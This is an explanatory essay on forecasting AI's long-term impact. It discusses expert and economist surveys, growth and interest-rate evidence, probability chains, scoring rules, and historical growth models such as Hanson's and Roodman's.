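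Profession explained little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists across the first three waves, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, but the result counts against the idea that economists are more skeptical of AI than engineers.

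### Level 9 without AGI

In the same 2026 wave, experts also made forecasts about AGI under the institute's strict definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but experts on average gave a 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 by the end of 2040. A median and an average do not combine exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many panelists think AI could match the impact of agriculture or the printing press without meeting the definition of AGI. That view is reasonable, because an AI that transformed science and education but failed at a few occupations would not qualify as AGI.

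### Later waves

The institute's summaries of two later LEAP waves, the ninth and tenth, include no new answers on Silver's scale, but they cover related questions.

The tenth wave, from June and July 2026, covered growth in advanced economies, which has averaged about 2% a year for two decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, a very large difference that growth figures mostly do not capture.

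The 11% for level 10 covers both good and bad outcomes. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Most of the 11% must therefore represent other outcomes, unless a few very worried experts pull the average far above the median.

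The panelists gave all these answers before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and they might now give higher numbers. But the experts' mean level rose by only 0.2 during the previous nine months of fast progress, so another update of that size would leave level 8 the most common answer.

There is little reason to trust experts more than superforecasters on this subject, or vice versa. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people from both groups. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups significantly underestimated AI progress.

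### What economists expect from rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and forecast US economic growth under each.

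| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14% | 3.3% |

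The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their overall growth forecast was only 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050. The next table shows the median forecasts for 2045–49, with 80% ranges. The typical respondent saw a 10% chance of growth below the range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
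|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Growth of 3.5% a year would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. That rate would be good by recent standards but far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Even the AI experts' upper figure is less than a third of that threshold.

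The economists' employment forecast is harder to reconcile with the scenario. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. By then, machines better than people at most jobs would have existed for twenty years, and in the models that produce explosive growth, machines would be doing nearly all the work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons. Many expected businesses to take decades to adapt, as they did with electricity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. That last reason is weak here because no rich country has ever had machines that surpass people at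 most tasks. The others are real obstacles, but it is less clear that they would still hold growth to 3.5% two decades later.

Among respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of these obstacles. Others thought American GDP might no longer mean much in such a world.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's interface may have lowered the forecasts by prominently displaying historical data. Someone who sees decades of growth between 0% and 5% may hesitate to enter 15%.

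### Whether they disagree about AI or about its effects

Two people can forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters differed mainly for the first reason: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded the opposite.

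To illustrate the test, suppose one forecaster gives rapid AI a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. Both expect growth of 2% without it and 12% with it. Their overall forecasts are then 3% and 5%, and the whole difference comes from how likely they think rapid AI is.

Now suppose that both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other expects 13%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 4.2%. This time the difference comes entirely from their views about AI's effects.

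Real forecasters differ in both ways, and each is also unsure of their own answer. Karger and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in 2050 the shares were:

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI progress there will be | 5.0% | 0.3% |
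| How fast growth will be, given that progress | 75.3% | 19.4% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for 19.7% of the total variance, and nearly all of it is about what growth would be at a given level of AI progress. Most of the variance arises because economists are individually very unsure what growth will be, even if they know how capable AI becomes.

A comparison by Karger and colleagues with LEAP answers from February 2026 supports the same conclusion. The LEAP panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' own respondents did, but forecast much the same economic outcomes.

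The calculation has some weaknesses. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one case, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. This can't explain much of the result, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. The economists may also have interpreted the rapid-progress scenario differently from one another. Their written explanations suggest that those who departed from the description mostly assumed better thinking machines and worse robots than it specified, which would lower growth if physical work is the bottleneck.

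A more important limit is that the result depends on how much people think AI will affect growth. In the first example, if both forecasters expected growth of only 3% with rapid AI, their overall forecasts would be 2.1% and 2.3%. They would disagree about the speed of AI progress as much as before, but their growth forecasts would barely differ. Most economists in the survey similarly expect rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. Among people who expect it to add ten or twenty points, disagreement about the speed of progress would affect growth forecasts far more.

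Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham could still be right about the dispute between economists and the heads of AI companies.

### Whether sceptics assume that progress stops

People who expect a very large impact often say that sceptics assume AI will stop improving. That is true of Acemoglu's calculation, which used the abilities of early systems, and partly true of Arnon's. But it doesn't explain these economists' answers, because their median forecast for 2050 rose by only one percentage point even when they were asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

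Convincing the typical economist that rapid progress is certain would therefore raise the forecast from 2.5% to about 3.5%. Raising it to 30% would require changing the economist's mind about weak links, adoption and physical production, which a new record on a test of AI capability can't do. Evidence that robots are taking over construction or nursing, or that companies are reorganising within months, would be directly relevant.

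The finding doesn't show that the economists are right. They may have thought carefully about bottlenecks, or they may have stayed close to familiar numbers because the scenario seemed so strange. The typical economist's 80% range of 1% to 7% leaves very little probability for explosive growth by 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can do nearly all human work. The longer period explains part of the gap, but the economists' range is still narrow for a situation no economy has been in.

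### Problems with the surveys

LEAP also asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of its descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The question caused confusion, and the institute first reported this answer as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

The share of panelists a forecaster expects to choose the rapid scenario is different from the probability that most panelists will choose it. A forecaster might be certain that AI in 2030 will be excellent at research but clumsy with dishes, and expect 23% of the panel to call that rapid. This forecaster would answer 23% while seeing almost no chance that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid.

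Readers pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and the announcement, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The error doesn't affect the results on Silver's scale, because respondents gave probabilities directly for that question. Karger and colleagues describe their 14% as a probability too, though it also concerns which scenario an expert panel would consider the best match.

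Another problem is that respondents had to choose the closest of only three scenarios, so "rapid" covers both AI that narrowly surpasses people and a vast superintelligence. The economists' 3.5% growth forecast applies to that whole range and isn't a forecast for superintelligence alone. Each scenario also combines a level of cognitive ability with a level of physical skill. In the slow scenario, scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that doubtful, but the scenario's description of household robots could still prove accurate in 2030.

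The experts who answer these surveys are also the ones who chose to take part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, which changed the results little. But they couldn't adjust for willingness to spend eight hours thinking about AI, which might go with unusual enthusiasm or unusual doubt.

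### What interest rates imply

Investors put money behind their expectations, so some economists look to long-term interest rates instead. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, depends on how impatient people are and how much richer they expect to become:

real interest rate = impatience + sensitivity × expected growth

"Sensitivity" measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Someone who expects to be rich soon has little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to attract savings. With impatience of 1% and a sensitivity of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Fear of extinction also raises it, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

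In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. Real yields on long-term US government bonds were low then and stayed below 3% through 2025.

Low bond yields are better evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI than against a moderate probability of it. If there is a 20% chance that everyone will be either extremely rich or dead in thirty years, then a payment due at that time has a 20% chance of being worth almost nothing to the person who receives it. That lowers the price of a bond making the payment by about 20%, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its yearly yield over the thirty years.

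| Chance that the payment is nearly worthless | Addition to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Government borrowing, central banks and worries about inflation can all move long-term yields by 0.7 percentage points, so nobody could detect a 20% chance of explosive growth from the yield alone, though an 80% chance would be much easier to detect.

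Economists also dispute whether expecting powerful AI should raise interest rates. A worker who thinks AI will take their job in ten years has a strong reason to save more and buy shares before wages fall. If enough people did this, rates could fall. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, a fall means that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, which would be a surprising response to better AI. The model may instead leave out something important, such as saving by worried workers.

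Investors could also be wrong, and few people have much reason to correct the mistake if they are. Betting on higher long-term rates can lose money for years before it pays off, and someone who correctly predicts explosive growth collects the winnings when an extra dollar matters least.

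## How to state the forecast in probabilities

Almost nothing could disprove the claim that AI "could be a 10" on Silver's scale. Someone who gives level 10 a 1% chance can agree with it, and so can someone who gives it 90%. A forecast that events can count for or against needs four things:

1. an event that other people can check
2. a date
3. a probability for every level, adding up to 1
4. the conditions the forecaster assumes, such as no war and no pause in AI development

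Defining the event needs the most care, because people use the same words for different things. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI "timelines": AI gaining particular abilities, AI changing the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI visibly taking control, and the death of everyone. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 and to change the physical world in 2045 could honestly give either year as their timeline.

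Making the probabilities add up to 1 exposes trade-offs. A forecaster who raises the probability of level 10 from 10% to 20% has to take ten percentage points from other levels, and it matters whether they come from level 9 or level 7. The LEAP question about Silver's scale requires probabilities that add up to 1 and sets a date, but it has no rule for deciding who was right.

### What forecasters have said

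In November 2026, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. According to their host's account in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they mainly disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil puts at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

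In the debate, Erdil himself gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, AI keeps improving AI on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. The host's version uses the top of Erdil's range, ends the period eleven months sooner and adds a result that Erdil didn't mention in that answer. Any of these changes could alter the right number.

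Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, but the host's summary doesn't define the term. A median also means only that the event is as likely to happen by that date as to happen later or never, so it doesn't give the probability of full automation by 2030 or 2060.

In 2025 Erdil told Patel that AI would do "literally everything" people can do remotely by around 2045. If full automation means the same thing, his median has moved five years closer. But in a conversation with Barnett recorded the same year, he put that milestone about 30 years away, or around 2055. Since his two 2025 answers differ by ten years, a five-year change is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. The trend since 2023, when he said 40 years, is clearer.

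Patel's change of mind is larger. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's results in mathematics impressed him, including an OpenAI model's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, and he thinks much of AI research is as easy to check as mathematics.

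Patel names an event and a date but gives no probability there, and "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. His earlier forecasts were more precise. Patel (2025) gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. Anyone can check in 2028 whether AI can do this. He also gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

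Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most complete of these forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from Kokotajlo's group. They define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They expect one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

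The AI researcher Paul Christiano also states a date, a probability and a condition. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, if nobody slows down. This forecast is hard to check because nobody could be sure that an AI had this power unless it tried to use it.

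| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2026 | Software-only singularity | Within three years | 10–20% | Not stated |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation, undefined | 2040 | 50% | Not stated |
| Patel, 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Patel, 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes | 2028 | 50% | Not stated |
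| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI could overthrow the government | Within a year | 33% | No slowdown |

These forecasts all concern what AI will be able to do. A forecast about level 10 also needs a probability that those abilities will change the world.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can break the path to level 10 into steps and multiply their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are only an illustration, for the event that AI has transformed the physical world by the end of 2040.

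| Step | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human researchers | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI progress then accelerates (fast) or doesn't (slow) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| This transforms the physical world | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing halts it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **All four steps** | **0.17** | **0.06** |

The total is 0.22. (The rounded figures add up to 0.23, but the exact ones add up to 0.224.)

The easiest mistake is to leave out a route. A forecaster who counted only the fast one would miss a quarter of the total. Even two routes may not be enough, because AI could transform the economy through ordinary work without ever matching the best researchers. Mowshowitz describes a version of this mistake in arguments about AI's dangers. People pick one bad scenario, point out that one of its many steps will probably fail, and conclude that things will go well.

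Another mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose bottlenecks are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each of three steps has a 0.8 chance of happening if they are weak and a 0.2 chance if they are strong. Each step then has a 0.5 chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 0.125. The true chance that all three happen is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 0.26, more than twice as high.

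Patel ran into this problem in the 2025 interview, where he had been thinking of when AGI would arrive and whether a software-only singularity would follow as independent questions. He asked how likely such a singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027. Tamay Besiroglu answered "quite high", because there would have been little time to add computing power, so software must have improved very quickly.

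Links can also lower the total. A sudden acceleration might frighten governments into stopping AI development. If the chance that nothing halts AI were 0.5 on the fast route instead of 0.7, that route would contribute 0.12 instead of 0.17. Lifland and colleagues and Christiano make their forecasts on the condition that nothing halts AI, but they are also calling for a pause.

Small errors also compound when a forecaster is too cautious at every step. Taking ten points off each probability in the fast route gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.08, half the original result. Adding ten points to each gives 0.30. Extra steps make this worse, since ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. It helps to also estimate the final probability directly and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

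AI that arrives late has little time to transform the physical world before the deadline, so the 0.5 in the fast route has to be an average over early and late arrivals. For example, if early arrival is twice as likely as late arrival, a 70% chance of transformation after an early arrival and a 10% chance after a late one average to 0.5.

### Writing out the whole forecast

The chain gives a probability only for level 10. The next table adds made-up probabilities for the other levels and a test for each. AI's level is the highest one whose test has been met by the end of 2040. "Halted" means that a ban, war or disaster stops AI development for most of the period. In this example, that has a 30% chance.

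| Level | Test | If AI is not halted | If AI is halted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | World energy use is at least ten times what it was in 2025 | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| 9 | World output grows at least 6% a year for five years, or a named panel ranks AI with the printing press | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| 8 | People in rich countries use AI in at least half of their working hours | 30% | 65% | 41% |
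| 7 or below | None of these | 5% | 15% | 8% |

One person could give level 10 a 32% chance and another 22% without disagreeing, because only the lower number accounts for the chance of a halt. Assuming no halt can also change which level is most likely. In this example, it is level 9 if nothing halts AI, but level 8 overall.

The tests are crude. World energy use might stay the same even if AI took control of governments and armies, so a forecaster who counts such a takeover as level 10 has to change the test and add a route to the chain. The panel covers changes that output doesn't reflect, such as much longer healthy lives. A crude test is still better than none, because people can argue about it before they know the result.

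### What a central estimate hides

The LEAP experts' mean level of 8.06 sounds like a forecast of another electricity.

Now suppose that each level really does have ten times the impact of the one below. If level 8 counts as 1 unit of impact, level 9 is 10 units and level 10 is 100. Multiplying each level's impact by the average probability the experts gave it in 2026 gives the expected impact:

| Level | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact | Share of total |
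|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 at most | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 3% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 | 80% |

The expected impact is 13.8 units, more than a typical level 9 technology would have, and level 10 supplies about 80% of it. Moving ten of the eleven percentage points of probability on level 10 to level 8 would cut the expected impact to 3.9 units but leave the median forecast at level 8. A forecaster who reports only a median or a mean level therefore leaves out the probability of level 10, which matters most to this calculation.

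The calculation supports reporting level 10 separately but not much more, because the factor of ten is Silver's analogy and not a measurement. Level 10's share would be 46% if each level had three times the impact of the one below, and 31% if each had twice the impact.

The 11% is also an average of very different opinions. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions. The average would be 11% if every expert said 11%, but also if one in nine was certain and the others said zero.

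The top of the scale is arbitrary too. Mowshowitz says one could call superintelligence an 11, since it would change the fate of the universe, not just the Earth. If one point of probability moved from level 10 to level 11, it would contribute as much expected impact as the ten points remaining at level 10. When possible impacts grow this fast, the least certain probability largely determines the expected impact.

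### How to score a forecast

After the date has passed, a scoring rule turns a probability into a measure of accuracy. The logarithmic rule is:

score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe. The table compares forecasts of 20% and 2% for level 10.

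| | Score for 20% | Score for 2% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 happens | −1.61 | −3.91 | 2.30 for the 20% forecast |
| Level 10 doesn't happen | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.20 for the 2% forecast |

If the true chance is q, the forecast of 20% has a better expected score than the forecast of 2% when q × 2.30 is greater than (1 − q) × 0.20, which means q must be above about 8%. If the true chance is 10%, for example, 2% is closer in percentage points but has the worse expected score. This is because the rule heavily penalises forecasters for giving a very low probability to something that then happens, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity in that case.

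The choice of scoring rule makes some difference. Under another common rule, which squares the error, a forecast of 20% scores better on average than one of 2% only if the true chance is above 11%.

One outcome is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. If the true chance of level 10 is 20%, there is still an 80% chance that it won't happen, and then a forecaster who said 2% will score better than one who said 20%. Judging forecasters fairly takes many questions, most of which have to resolve long before 2040.

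Because Lifland and colleagues had published a number, they could see that their model was probably wrong and look for the reason. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. That forecast gets a logarithmic score below −3.2, twice as bad as the score for a forecast of 20%. It may not have missed by as much as it seems, though, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

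### Why bets on extreme outcomes pay badly

Bets are another way to make people take their forecasts seriously, but they work poorly for level 10. Suppose someone gives it a 20% chance by 2040. For an ordinary event, they should be willing to stake $20 to win $80. But as with long-term bonds, the $80 is worth much less to them if level 10 happens.

If they expect a dollar in that world to be worth a tenth as much to them as a dollar now, they need to win $800 for the same $20 stake. Someone who accepts only those odds seems to put the chance at about 2.4%, when they believe it is 20%. A prediction market would understate the chance of level 10 for the same reason.

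The delay makes the bet even less attractive. At 4% interest, the $20 stake would grow to about $35 by 2040 without risk. The other side might also be unable or unwilling to pay.

One solution is for the sceptic to give the believer $100 today, which the believer repays with interest in 2040 unless level 10 has happened. The repayment on an ordinary loan at 4% would be $173. A believer who gives level 10 a 20% chance should be willing to promise up to $216, because they expect to repay only 80% of the time. A sceptic who gives it a 2% chance expects to receive $212 on average, so both sides think they are getting a good deal. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to have the money in 2040, which makes large bets of this kind impractical.

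### What to forecast instead

Short-term questions avoid most of these problems. They resolve soon enough for people to learn from the results, and while money still has its ordinary value. The most useful ones have answers that would greatly change the forecast for 2040.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 22% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040. If it will, they think there is a 60% chance that robots will do most of the work on some ordinary building sites by 2030. If it won't, they think the chance is 20%. Seeing such robots by 2030 should raise their forecast to 46%, and not seeing them should lower it to 12%. A new record on a mathematics test would be much less useful evidence, because people who expect level 8 also expect new records.

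Some forecasters have named such signs in advance. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that he would change his views substantially if an AI could download an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam, one too new for it to have read about, and finish it. OpenAI earning $500 billion would also change his mind, but $100 billion would not. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Erdil's prediction about games comes true, anyone who shared Besiroglu's view will have to expect full automation sooner or explain why the sign was less important than it seemed.

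*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) also suggests measuring how quickly AI masters new games and, as a harder test, whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

Revenue tracks impact more closely than test scores do, because customers pay for work that helps them. Erdil told Barnett that his biggest recent mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue, and that he had learned more from that revenue than from their results in mathematics. But he also pointed out to Patel that people spend trillions of dollars on oil, so high revenue alone doesn't show that AI will transform the economy.

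Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also use revenue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They previously relied on METR's time horizons, and changed their method partly because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to replace those programmers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of LEAP questions about AI speeding up its own development.

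The best indicators cover every step of the chain, including those that have nothing to do with AI research:

| Step | Question for the next few years |
|---|---|
| AI matches the best researchers | Would an AI company rather lose its human researchers than its AI? |
| Progress accelerates | How fast do outside evaluators think progress is, compared with a year earlier? |
| The physical world changes | Can robots do household and building work at human speed, and is electricity generation growing faster? |
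| Nothing halts it | Have the United States and China agreed to limit AI development? |

A forecaster who uses indicators well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. In the building-site example, the possible rise to 46% and the possible fall to 12% balance exactly when each is weighted by its probability. In 2025, Barnett asked Erdil why, if new evidence always made his dates earlier, he didn't move them all the way now. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to show a bias.

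Kokotajlo's group has revised more often. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say they had promised to update in both directions, but their April, August and November updates all moved towards earlier dates. Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides broader evidence of a bias. He compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters furthest behind. That is a good reason to expect new abilities sooner, but much weaker evidence about how quickly those abilities will change the world.

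Conditional forecasts separate these two questions. In 2025, Barnett's median date for sufficiently capable AI was 10 to 15 years away. The middle of his range for the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth was 75%. At that figure, the chance of explosive growth reaches 50% only when the chance of capable AI reaches two thirds, so his median date for explosive growth was 20 or more years away. Someone who put the chance that capable AI would cause explosive growth at only 40% would have no median date for that growth, however soon they expected the AI.

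Erdil and Kokotajlo could each estimate the probability of reaching level 10 by 2040 if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028, and the probability if it doesn't. If their estimates were similar, they would disagree only about how soon AI will take over AI research, and the next two years would largely settle that. If their estimates were far apart, they would also disagree about what such AI could do to the world, and they would need to watch robots, power stations and laboratories to find out who was right.

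## How to defend the forecast against objections

Some people will call a 22% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040 absurdly high, and others will call it complacently low. The forecaster can answer both by explaining where the starting estimate came from, what evidence changed it, and what would change it again. Much of the disagreement is about the starting estimate.

### Two histories of growth

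One side starts from the past 150 years, when American income per person grew about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, while the other looks back 12,000 years, over which the growth rate of world output rose from almost nothing. Davidson points out in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%.

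The shorter record is more recent and has much better data, but nobody can fully explain why growth has been so steady. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shows that standard models produce steady growth only if economists build it in. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he notes that the most plausible explanation is steady population growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth hardly changed.

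Growth could also slow. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If productivity now rises 1% a year and keeps adding the same amount each year, it will double in a century, and its growth rate will have halved to 0.5%.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into a few long periods of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last. In his preferred model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years once it has fully taken over. If the next jump is like the earlier ones, the economy after it will double about every two weeks.

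That figure is much less certain than it sounds. Hanson's other model fits the data almost as well, and its estimates for the next doubling time run from 18 days to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which isn't explosive. The preferred model also implies that world growth would reach 5–6% a year by 2020, but Roodman's figures show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, averaging 3.7% a year.

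Hanson tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. The preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low because the model put the industrial economy's takeover four decades too late. Growth modes are good evidence that another acceleration is possible, but they don't reliably show when it would happen.

### Roodman's accelerating growth

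Roodman replaces the separate periods with one rule, in which a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate = constant × output^0.55

Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling comes sooner. The reasoning is that a larger economy produces more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) adds random shocks to this rule and fits it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. History stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulations. But the model also predicts infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable and could explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

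The model predicts recent decades badly. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, actual output was surprisingly high relative to its predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low at every data point since 1990. By 2019 the model was predicting growth of about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar forecast. They fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that the formula worked until the 1990s and then failed. A curve can fail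 even after fitting two millennia of data and correctly predicting the next thirty years.

Davidson attributes the break in such curves to a change in family size. More people used to have more ideas, which fed still more people, but from about 1880 families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI that could replace workers would restore this feedback loop. On this account, the long record is a good guide only if AI can do most of the work people do.

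The evidence for the loop is mixed. Michael Kremer compared five regions, from Eurasia to tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, that had been cut off from one another for about 10,000 years. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by original population, a match with a 1 in 120 probability by chance. But the regions with more people also had more land and a wider choice of crops and animals. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, disagrees with Davidson about whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, and the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question.

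### Setting a starting estimate from few cases

Nobody has built AGI before, so a forecaster can't count past successes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts instead from the years in which researchers tried and failed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, and n years have since gone by without success, the chance of success within the next T years is:

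chance = T ÷ (X + n + T − 1)

Davidson counts from 1956, when AI research began as a field, so by 2020, 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

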